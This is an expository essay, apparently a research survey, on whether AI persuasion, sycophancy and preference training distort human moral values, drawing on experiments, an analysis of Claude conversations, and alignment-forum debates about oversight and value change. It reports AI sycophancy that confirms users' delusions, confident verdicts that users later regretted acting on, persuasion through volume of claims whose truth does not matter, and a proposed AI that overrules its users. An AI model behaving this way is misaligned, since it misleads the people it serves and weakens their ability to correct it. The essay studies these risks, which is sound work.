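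The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. The table shows the average ratings of participants who completed the follow-up.

| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatted about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

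The push for leniency lowered ratings by half a point at first and by two thirds of a point after two weeks. The push for strictness raised them by 1.25 points at first and by about 1.5 points after two weeks. Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, but the overall effect on those ratings had disappeared by the follow-up.

Part of these shifts may be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the middle when people repeat them. A participant who usually thinks favouritism deserves a 6 might give it an 8 just after losing a job to the boss's cousin, and her next rating will probably be lower even if nobody tries to persuade her. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the same direction, towards the middle. The neutral cases don't rule out regression to the mean, because their average started near the middle, so high ratings could have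 fallen and low ones risen without changing it much.

Teng and colleagues answered this objection by separating the neutral cases that started with high ratings from those that started with low ones. Immediately after the conversations, neither group had moved significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had argued about had. That is fair evidence of an immediate effect, though for leniency the difference was barely statistically significant. Between the second rating and the follow-up, the high neutral ratings fell, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered barely changed. The researchers concluded that the persuasion had lasted. But both sets of high ratings had fallen by then, and the paper does not compare their total falls. If the neutral ratings had also dropped by two thirds of a point, the chatbot would have had no lasting effect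 on the high ratings it argued about.

People's opinions about these cases were also easy to shift. The researchers chose behaviour that an earlier group had rated as moderately wrong, and that group's average confidence in its ratings was between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9. People who are unsure whether a judge may try a friend's case can change their minds without giving up any principle. The experiment also had no human persuaders, so it can't show that AI had more influence than a classmate would have had. The paper suggests that AI persuasion may last longer than human influence, because an older study found that conformity to other people's opinions faded within three days. However, the two studies used different tasks.

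Some of the changes may have been improvements. The chatbot had instructions to raise considerations such as the pressure someone was under or the harm they could have foreseen, and to make the final rating more reflective. A participant who had overlooked these had a good reason to change her answer, though she might still object to the chatbot's hidden aim.

### Advice with and without reasons

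Other experiments suggest that people often follow an AI system's moral advice even when it comes without an argument. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people trusted human advisers more than AI systems but were equally persuaded by both in everyday moral dilemmas. In another of their experiments, an AI system gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than no reasons did, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reported a similar result for dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save five.

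In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants reversed their verdict on diverting the trolley after reading an AI-generated counterargument, and 37% reversed their verdict on pushing the man. No comparison group read a counterargument from a person, so these figures don't show whether the AI was more persuasive than a person would have been. Trolley verdicts are also easy to change, as the order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments showed.

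If people are no more likely to follow an AI system's moral advice when it comes with good reasons, they are treating the system as an authority and would probably have followed the opposite advice as readily. This matters for oversight as well as private decisions, because an overseer who defers to the system's moral advice is no longer checking it.

### Two chatbots with different moral theories

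Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, controlled better for drift in people's answers. They randomly assigned 124 people to one of two chatbots, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules and the other from utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with their chatbot before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more. The two groups began with nearly the same scores, so chance drift should have affected both equally.

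The scores came from a method called *process dissociation*, which, unlike a single count of "utilitarian" answers, can distinguish someone who cares about results from someone who simply minds harm less. In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone produces the better overall result, and in the other ten it does not. A person's utilitarian score, U, is the share of harms she rejects when they don't improve the result minus the share she rejects when they do. Her rule-based score, D, is the share she rejects when they do improve it, divided by 1 − U. Suppose she rejects nine of the ten harms that don't improve the result and five of the ten that do. Then U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and D is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83.

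Each chatbot raised the score for its own moral theory and left the other score about the same. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule-based score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.73 means that the average person who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot was more utilitarian than about 77% of those who had talked to the other one.

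That is a large difference, and random assignment makes it more convincing than the Hong Kong result. Lyu and colleagues infer that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments, but the experiment could not establish this. The follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas people had discussed, so they could have repeated verdicts they remembered. New dilemmas would have better tested whether they had adopted a principle.

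A second experiment, with 274 Americans, did look beyond the dilemmas. After talking to one of the chatbots, or judging the dilemmas alone, participants said how likely they would be to vote for 11 new policies, including mandatory vaccination and assisted dying. The researchers estimated that the rule-based chatbot made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 by raising their rule-based scores. The utilitarian chatbot had no clear effect of this kind. Random assignment supports the link from chatbot to score, but the link from score to vote is only a correlation. Something else, such as religion, could explain why people with high rule-based scores oppose assisted dying. The votes were also hypothetical, and people cast them in the same session. Still, this is the closest that any of these experiments came to showing a change in values, because a principle that affects questions nobody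 has discussed is much more like a value than a rating is.

### Changed opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, which most of the other experiments did not, but it studied political opinions rather than moral dilemmas. People recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated their agreement again.

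The AI systems moved people's agreement with a proposal by 13 to 14 points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Ordinary members of the public moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and doing about eight hours of paid research. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

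The debaters improved only slightly after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about 90 seconds before each one. Without these limits, it replied almost instantly with almost 300 words. The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more.

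The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of true claims. People were also barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of the claims were false. This resembles the problem with the nurse's 20-step argument, since nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes. Human persuaders may also benefit from people's inability to check every claim, but they type too slowly to exploit it as much.

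AI's advantage over people shrank with time. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. Among these people, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Because the study compares AI with people and follows up months later, it is close to the test needed for the argument about AI and human values. It supports the claim that AI persuades better than people do, at least in writing and between strangers. But the lasting effect of one conversation was small, and no one has tested whether the effects of daily conversations would add up or keep wearing off.

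AI can also influence people who have not asked for an argument. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in which slanted AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even when the researchers had warned them about the slant.

People can change their opinion of a policy without changing their values. For example, someone who opposes a tax because he thinks it's unfair may support it once somebody shows him that it falls mainly on the rich. In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026), Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh studied a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit anyone who changes it. Successful persuaders tended to share the poster's values from the start, or to express values closer to the poster's as the conversation went on. The forum data can't show what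 caused the persuasion, but they suggest that people often change their minds by applying values they already have. If AI mostly persuades in the same way, it may change people's opinions a lot without changing their values.

### Changed conduct

After their policy experiments, Hackenburg's team gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some had first talked to an AI system and others to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered everyone a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

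Changes in opinion are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI tried to change their attitudes or get them to sign real petitions and donate money. They found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. A chatbot may therefore change someone's moral opinion without changing how she treats her mother, or the reverse.

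### What happens in ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people or to take a side, whereas ordinary users mostly want help with something. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. For each, they counted the conversations with severe *potential* for distortion and those with signs that it had happened.

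| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Action | A user hands over decisions in many parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

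About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In typical cases of value distortion, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude gave a confident verdict, sometimes calling the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users seldom disagreed.

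Potential is a loose measure, because a friend who says "you're right, leave him" would also count, and that advice might be sound. The evidence that something went wrong is stronger for actions, since some users sent messages that Claude had written and later told it they regretted doing so.

The study detected no value distortion, but it could have missed cases because it relied on signs such as regret within the same conversation. It would have missed the teacher, who was pleased with the argument and never saw its flaw. Someone whose values had changed completely might also show no regret.

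Claude models also did most of the rating. In a sample checked against human ratings, over 95% were within one step on a four-step scale, but a one-step error can turn a mild case into a moderate one. Severe cases are so rare that if the raters wrongly flagged just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of reality, mistakes would make up about two thirds of the severe cases in the table. The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the rates too low. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product, although the results they published do not flatter it. They describe their method as a broad overview rather than a precise count.

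### Sycophancy and approval

When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, the most common cause was *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Claude endorsed what people already believed much more often than it made up false information. Some users described ordinary events, such as a technical glitch, as proof that someone was following them. Claude agreed, and they went on to build a more elaborate story. Persuasion experiments miss this kind of influence because they measure how far people move from their starting view, whereas a sycophantic system can make a person far more certain of the view she already holds.

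Users seem to like conversations that have the potential to distort their views or actions. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average when there were signs that users' values or actions had actually been distorted, probably because one of those signs was regret. The feedback data therefore included some apparent cases of value distortion, although the week in December had none. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

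This matters because developers often train AI systems with a *preference model*, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models with 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement. Claude wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers looked at which answer the model rated highest in larger and larger selections of them. The share of top-rated answers that took over the user's judgement hardly changed as the selections grew, whereas it would have risen if the model had favoured such answers. The model was less biased towards them than users' ratings would suggest, but training with it would do little to discourage them.

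In the same feedback data, potential distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. New models may have contributed, as may changes in who gives feedback and how much people confide in Claude.

### Benefits

The same persuasive power can correct errors. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), conversations with GPT-4 lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. These are factual beliefs, but moral judgements often depend on factual beliefs. Defenders of slavery claimed that slaves were contented, for example, and someone who stops believing that a minority is plotting against her country may stop wanting to punish it, without any change in her values.

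Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion could leave people better informed, because it works by supplying a lot of information. That depends on whether the information is true. In their experiments, some AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Costello and colleagues, who had earlier found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracies, report in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) that AI can also increase it.

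## Does keeping a human in the loop correct errors or pass them on?

A person in the loop can catch an AI system's mistakes but can also introduce her own. Claude's users, for example, gave more thumbs up than average to conversations that risked distorting their views, and developers train later systems on ratings of this kind. Whether training removes or spreads a rater's mistakes depends largely on how many other raters make them too.

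### From one rating to the next rater's advice

Suppose a developer shows raters two answers to the teacher's question about what grown children owe their parents. One argues that obligations come only from consent. The other mentions the drowning child and is less tidy. Sixty percent of the raters miss the flaw in the first answer and prefer it.

The raters' choices become feedback data, and the developer fits a reward function to them. In a common method, the flawed answer's reward exceeds the other's by the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the flawed answer, here ln(60/40), or about 0.41. It gets the higher reward because nothing in the data marks the majority's choice as a mistake.

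Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more common. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the system's earlier behaviour, and a number called β sets the penalty's strength. If the system gave both answers equally often before this training, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is to give the flawed answer with odds of (60/40)^(1/β). The table also shows the result if only 40% of raters prefer the flawed answer.

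| β | Flawed answers after training, if 60% of raters prefer them | If 40% prefer them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

With a weak penalty, training nearly eliminates a mistake that most raters avoid, and makes a mistake that most raters share almost universal.

Now suppose that new raters ask the trained system for advice before they choose. Half follow it, and the rest judge as the first group did. With β at 0.1, the share who prefer the flawed answer rises from 60% to 79%. If only 40% of the first group had preferred it, the advice would have cut that share to 21%. These figures are invented and real training is messier, but the example shows how the system's advice can strengthen whichever side started with a majority.

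The mistake can also spread to other questions, because the reward function scores answers that no rater has seen. If it has learned to score neat arguments higher in general, it will do so on questions about promises and charity too.

More feedback can fix only some of these problems. New ratings will reveal where a reward function doesn't match the raters' judgments, for instance where it rewards long answers they find tedious. But if the raters themselves are wrong, new ratings from similar people will repeat their mistake.

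### When more raters help

A developer could ask many people the same question and go with the majority. Condorcet worked out the mathematics of this in 1785. If 101 raters judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time when each rater is right 55% of the time, but only about 16% of the time when each is right 45% of the time.

So a small improvement in the raters can matter a great deal if it takes them past the halfway mark. This supports Shah's suggestion to train the people who supervise AI systems until they no longer have the problems Dai describes. But a small decline that takes raters below that mark can do just as much harm.

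All this assumes that the raters' errors are independent. But the raters might all copy one source, such as an AI adviser that is right as often as they are. Or each question's wording might push them all the same way, raising each rater's chance of being right by 20 percentage points on half the questions and lowering it by 20 on the other half.

| How the 101 raters judge | Majority right, if each is right 55% of the time | If each is right 45% of the time |
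|---|---|---|
| Independently | 84% | 16% |
| All copy one source half the time | 70% | 30% |
| All copy one source every time | 55% | 45% |
| Wording pushes everyone up or down by 20 points | 50% | 50% |

Shared bias makes a good panel worse and a bad panel better. In the last row, the good panel does worse than one of its members would alone. Adding raters doesn't fix this. With 1,001 raters, the 84% in the first row rises to 99.9%, but the last row stays at 50%.

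Philosophers' choices about the deadly disease show how strong this effect could be. Most of them avoided the gamble under one wording and took it under the other, so the majority vote of a 101-person panel would almost certainly change with the wording too. A developer who saw only one of the votes might think it was reliable.

Using different kinds of judges may not make their errors independent either. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, notes that an image designed to fool one classifier often fools others and can even lead them to the same wrong answer. One explanation is that the classifiers have all learned patterns that are useful but fragile. People may share errors for a similar reason. Most of us trust fluent explanations because people who explain something fluently usually understand it, but an AI system can be fluent about things it doesn't understand.

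### Can the problem wait?

In December 2018, Dai asked in the comments under "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" why AI safety researchers so rarely discussed the similarity between human and machine failures. Shah thought the similarity was weaker than it seemed. He expected people's quick judgements to be "horribly wrong" in unfamiliar environments, but he trusted explicit reasoning more. He also thought that researchers who hoped to improve safety step by step, as AI became more capable, could leave this problem for later.

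Dai replied that careful reasoning might eventually reach the right answers, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, but that it could often be wrong in the meantime. He added that perhaps only a few people reason well enough to get there. He wanted researchers who postponed the problem to at least acknowledge that somebody would have to solve it. Shah agreed, and guessed that most of his colleagues would say in private that the problem was worth thinking about.

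Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human preferences, accepted more of Dai's case. He agreed that deliberating correctly is hard, and "much harder than manipulating values". But he asked what the comparison with machine learning added, since the remedies for human error look so different from the remedies for software errors. He also thought he could contribute more to the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its user wants, with which he had years of experience.

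Dai answered that the comparison had changed how he pictured human error. He used to imagine something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases, but now he pictured a small region of sensible judgement surrounded by bad judgement. People can find and fix bugs one by one, but if Dai's newer picture is right, almost any large change in how people live could take them outside the region where their judgement works.

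In another exchange in late 2018, Dai said he thought well-motivated AI was about as likely to cause an existential catastrophe by corrupting human values as badly motivated AI was to cause one by other means. (An existential catastrophe is extinction or a permanent loss of most of the future's value.) He put both risks above 20%, assuming "superhuman AI within 20 subjective years". Subjective years seem to measure the amount of thinking and change, which AI could speed up, rather than calendar time.

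Christiano thought work on value drift was about a tenth as valuable as work on AI's motives. He argued that a careful person could let a trustworthy AI system manage her affairs while she reflected in peace, then take back control when she was ready. He thought the bigger obstacle was that most people don't care how their values change, and that research on drift wouldn't make them care. Dai found this claim hard to reconcile with Christiano's low estimate of the damage, about 2%, unless that figure covered only the part that research could prevent.

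They disagreed less about what to do. Dai counted roughly 20 full-time researchers working on AI's motives and none on value corruption, and said that even a risk one tenth the size should have two researchers. Christiano thought that was about right. Neither man had data behind his figures, and Dai said he wasn't sure how to argue for his, so the figures are best read as signs of how worried each man was.

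Shah and Dai returned to the subject in February 2019, in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Shah described how a corrigible AI might protect careful overseers by holding back any question that might corrupt them until they had worked out, with its help, which questions were dangerous. Dai doubted that its help would be good enough, because he expected AI to speed up technology more than philosophy. Shah wondered if the opposite might happen. He suggested that humans are barely capable of philosophy, so AI may have more room to improve on them there, but he called his intuitions on this fragile and probably wrong.

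Whether the problem can wait depends heavily on which of them is right. Waiting is a reasonable plan if AI will make the problem easier before it does much harm. That plan was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now that AI systems can out-persuade champion debaters, although most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months.

### Answering to idealised people

Dai proposed that AI systems should ultimately answer to *idealised humans* instead of actual ones. His example is a whole-brain emulation, a software copy of a person's brain, living in a safe and familiar virtual world with others like it. Nobody can manipulate these people, and they meet strange situations only when they feel ready. The AI's final goal would be to do whatever a group of them would want after long reflection.

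No one can run such a simulation, so Dai added a second part. The AI would start by learning from actual people, but only to estimate what the idealised ones would say. Suppose it learns over ten years that its users want more and more time with AI companions. An ordinary system would treat this as their new preference. Dai's system could eventually become powerful enough to work out the idealised people's answer itself, and if they would value friendship more, it could stop following its users and try to undo the change. Dai warned that a system that adopted this design late probably wouldn't reverse the corruption that had already happened.

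Shah objected that he would often trust people who are living through a situation over people who think about it from a safe distance. One example in the discussion was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners but quickly changed his mind when he underwent it himself. Christiano answered that idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views. Shah agreed in general but doubted that they would choose to be waterboarded, however much they might learn from it.

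Dai himself doubts that idealised people would be perfectly safe. They might, for example, selfishly ask for things that benefit the copies in the virtual world instead of the people outside it. Christiano credits another participant, Vladimir Slepnev, with the worry that they might realise they were probably in a simulation and behave differently. They would also still have human brains, so if people find certain bad arguments convincing even when calm, a group of copies could talk itself into one without a manipulator. Dai thought it might be safer to give AI an explicit understanding of how philosophical reasoning works, but nobody has that understanding.

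The proposal also makes it harder to tell whether the AI is working. When it overrules its users, they cannot tell whether they have been corrupted or it has miscalculated, since they could check its reasoning only with the judgement it has declared unreliable.

### Why people might stay in charge anyway

AI has no better record as a moral judge. Its developers trained it on human writing and human ratings, and people grade any test of its moral judgement. Giving it the final decision could therefore keep many human errors while removing a check on any new ones AI introduces. Shah pointed out that people have tried for thousands of years to work out what is good without reaching much consensus, and he was pessimistic that AI could do better on its first attempt without human feedback. Dai replied that this is very little thinking compared with what future computers could do, and that AI could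 improve on human judgement without being completely right. Even if so, an overseer would still need some way to recognise the improvement.

According to an argument on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, even an excellent model of human judgement shouldn't replace actual people, because the model learns from objections people have already made. In a critical new case, it could reasonably predict that nobody would mind when any real person would be horrified, and asking someone would reveal the mistake. This only partly answers Dai, who trusts people least in the same new cases where a model is most likely to fail. But people and AI systems may fail in different new cases, and then each can catch some of the other's mistakes.

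In a post listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page, Rishub Jain and Sophie Bridgers argue that people and AI should share the work of training, evaluating and monitoring AI systems. They accept that human control has risks, but warn that AI systems could learn to deceive their overseers or behave differently once in use. The pooling figures suggest that sharing the work will be most effective if people record their own verdicts before they see the AI's.

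People can also hold human decision-makers to account. Justice Holmes signed the ruling against Carrie Buck and gave his reasons, so later critics knew whom to blame and what to attack. Voters can remove an official, and a patient can sue a doctor. No one can punish an AI system in any way that clearly matters to it, and its developers can say they didn't foresee what it would do. But accountability does little to correct an official's mistake when the public shares it.

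People who keep control can also change their minds later, as they did about slavery and sterilisation. But they may be unable to overrule AI even if they keep the right to. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano gave two reasons why it may be hard to take work back from AI. There may be no other way to do the work as efficiently, so anyone who stops using AI falls behind unless others stop too. People may also be unsure whether things are going well or badly, especially in a world with ten AI systems for every human. If so, a human in the loop who only signs off on decisions would not be enough. Some people would have to keep doing the work themselves, at extra cost, so that others could compare the results and have someone to hand the work back to.

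## What separates a change of values from a corruption of values?

Anyone who wants to protect human values from AI has to say which changes count as damage. One reader of Dai's 2018 post doubted that this was possible. An image classifier that labels a cat as a dog is wrong because the animal is a cat. But if a person's values are the standard an AI should follow, the reader asked, what could make those values wrong? If the answer is "the moral facts", the reader added, then AI should follow those facts rather than anyone's values. Another participant in these discussions argued that what is corruption under one ethical system is improvement under another. For example, a slaveholder whose son became an abolitionist could have said that his son's values had been corrupted.

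Dai answered that people have a small region of sensible judgement, outside which their values behave more or less randomly. The reader replied that every basic value is arbitrary, since a value with a further reason behind it isn't basic. The reader also expected to be indifferent between two utterly alien situations, not to rank them at random. Dai responded that a value someone acquired because a cosmic ray hit her brain still seems more arbitrary than one she learned as a child or can defend with a deep philosophical argument. He partly conceded the point about alien situations, suggesting that people apply their values to mental models of the world, so they have nothing to evaluate when a situation is too strange to model.

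The cosmic ray is a convincing example because nobody would defend a value with that origin. Dai's other examples are less convincing. Germans who went to school under the Nazis learned antisemitism as children, but that doesn't make it more trustworthy. Dai assumes in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that people can be wrong about their own values, and lists possible distortions. One is giving too much weight to a contemporary religion or ideology, though a believer would say the error is Dai's. Others concern how people form their values, such as having no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, or admiring moral certainty more than doubt. People with opposed values are more likely to agree that these are distortions.

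### Judging the process

The alignment researcher Nora Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change entirely by the process that produced it. In her series of posts *The Value Change Problem*, she argues from three premises: human values can change, some changes are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to influence which changes happen. She concludes that designers must avoid building AI that causes illegitimate changes or prevents legitimate ones.

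She borrowed the word "legitimate" from political philosophy. Voters whose candidate lost can accept that the election was fair. Similarly, a father can hate his son's new politics and admit that the son arrived at them honestly. This answers part of the sceptic's question, because people can use the test without first agreeing on which values are best.

Ammann argues against the view that basic values never change. Someone who wants a yellow box because it contains chocolates will lose interest when the box is empty, but she likes chocolate as much as before. On the view Ammann rejects, a man who learns to love poetry has likewise only found a new source of pleasure. She objects that anyone can invent a deeper, fixed value to account for any change, so the theory would fit every possible life and so explain nothing. She also points out that early values can develop in several directions.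 A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a powerful state can keep the peace. If the child's hatred of violence fits both outcomes, then growing up has added something to it.

### Does the person endorse the value now?

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of free will suggests testing a person's values by asking whether she wholeheartedly stands behind them. A smoker may have a desire about her desire to smoke, such as wishing it would stop controlling her. On Frankfurt's account, she acts freely if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, writers on autonomy, or self-government, adopted his account as a model of their own subject.

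*Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) retells a counterexample by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth worked for years to become a kind person, while Chuck worked just as hard to rid himself of his last doubts about cruelty. One night a team of psychologists erases Beth's values and implants Chuck's, but leaves her memories intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, so she thinks it over, decides that morality is a system for weaklings, and kills him with no reservations. Beth passes Frankfurt's test, and so would anyone Lifton's prison officials had converted as completely as they hoped.

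Frankfurt accepted this result. He wrote in 2002 that it was irrelevant whether natural forces or a manipulator had given a person her character. But he was discussing whether she is morally responsible for her actions. Someone can agree with him that Beth is to blame for the killing and still say that the psychologists corrupted her values.

Gerald Dworkin later weakened the requirement for autonomy from endorsing one's desires to being able to ask whether one identifies with them. A recruit who has learned to silence every doubt with a stock phrase would fail this test, but Beth would pass it, even though she answers the question with Chuck's values. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) explains that manipulation can distort people's judgements about their desires as easily as the desires themselves, and that checking those judgements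 against higher ones starts an endless regress. Many philosophers have therefore added conditions about how the person came to be as she is.

### How did she acquire it?

John Christman proposed such a condition in 1991. A person's desire is her own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. She must also have been able to reflect on the process without self-deception or influences that block reflection. The desires the psychologists gave Beth fail this condition because she would certainly have resisted the process.

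A cult convert who watched each step of her conversion and welcomed it is harder to classify. Christman can say that the cult had blocked her reflection, but then the verdict depends on which influences count as blocking, and the cult will disagree about that. The test can also be too strict. Take a man who values honesty because his father beat him for lying. He resisted the beatings and still thinks they were wrong, but he would not give up honesty. Christman could reply that the man has since made the value his own by finding better reasons for it. If so, a bad origin is a reason to re-examine a value, but not always to drop it.

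Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call people's wishes about how their preferences form "preference-change preferences". They cite Colburn's argument that hidden influence violates autonomy because its targets can't correctly understand why they want what they want. Almost nobody could meet a requirement to know where their values came from, since, as Cyr notes, ordinary people can't trace the exact origins of their motives. A weaker and more plausible requirement is that the influence still works once the person knows about it. An advertisement that makes savers feel pathetic may stop working, and so fail this requirement, when they learn that a lender paid for it.

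Mele and others focus on whether the change bypassed a person's capacities for controlling her own mind. In *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion*, De Marco (2021) discusses Pat, a mediocre father who spent years turning himself into a wonderful one. A second father, Paul, ends up with similar values through a sudden intervention that bypassed those capacities. Many people think that only Pat is responsible for what he then does as a father.

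*Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* quotes a precise version of the condition. A person is not responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

- For years, his values ruled out even wanting to do it.
- He was responsible for having those values.
- A very recent bypassing, for which he was not responsible and to which he did not consent, suddenly and radically transformed them.
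- His new values leave him unable to do otherwise, or able to do so only because of other values that the bypassing produced.

This covers Beth's case, but few of the changes that AI might cause. If a view shifts a little in each of a hundred conversations, no single shift is sudden or radical. Ordinary conversation may not count as bypassing either. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* compares three ways of making someone believe that the Earth is flat. A speaker could argue for it, a device could deliver the same argument by stimulating the part of their brain that processes sound, or a device could produce the belief directly. Only the third method bypasses the person, because in the first two they can still check the idea against their other beliefs. A chatbot's argument is like the speaker's. The teacher was able to check the argument about consent, and she did, but badly.

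De Marco argues that views like Mele's also need revision because a manipulator could delete values instead of implanting them. Suppose a drug removed a man's love for his friends and left only his old love of comfort. He would hold no value that he had acquired in the wrong way, yet he would live quite differently. Consent doesn't settle every case either, since a patient might agree to deep brain stimulation for a tremor without agreeing to care about different things. In *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life*, De Marco (2019) asks whether patients are responsible for what they do after this treatment.

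Values can also be distorted without a manipulator. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster described *adaptive preferences*, which people form by unconsciously lowering their opinion of what they can't have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A woman whose country bars women from universities may sincerely say that study never appealed to her. Elster contrasted this unconscious process with deliberately training oneself to want what is possible. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it would disappear if the missing option became available, so we could ask whether a man who gave up on friendship for an AI companion would change his mind if his friends came back. But the sign is imperfect, because people who adapt to a disability often find new things to value, and they may keep valuing them even if a cure becomes available.

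### What would she have said before, or later?

Another test is whether the person's earlier self would have approved of the change. It protects Beth's values, but it would have protected the slaveholder's too. A person whose every change passed this test could learn new facts and skills but could never find out that she had cared about the wrong things.

The test's result also depends on which earlier self is asked. A woman who gives 20% of her income to charity might be willing, in any year, to accept a cut of two percentage points but no more. After ten such yearly cuts, she would give nothing. Each year's self would have approved of the next cut, but the self who gave 20% would have been appalled by the result.

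Agnes Callard uses the word *aspiration* for one kind of change in values that the earlier self can't properly judge. Someone who finds jazz boring may suspect there is something good in it and spend months listening, trying to hear what her friends hear. She acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of a value she hopes to understand later. Callard considers this a rational way to acquire values. The earlier self can approve of the attempt, but not yet of the love of jazz.

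Changes of values are even harder to judge when they come from what L. A. Paul calls *transformative experiences*. Having a first child can change what a person cares about in ways she could not have imagined. Paul also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say they love it, but you can't know what it would be like for you, and becoming a vampire might make anyone love being one. Your approval afterward would then be as uninformative as your doubts beforehand. Paul suggests choosing by whether you want to discover who you would become. That may be the best anyone can do, but it doesn't settle whether the new values are an improvement.

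Sometimes a person has no earlier opinion to consult. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, describes a Californian teenager of the 1990s who develops a second life online and comes to care about open access and playful affiliation. These values don't replace earlier ones, because he is young and the situation is new. Nickel calls this *emergent* value change. Children who grow up talking to AI systems may form values in much the same way.

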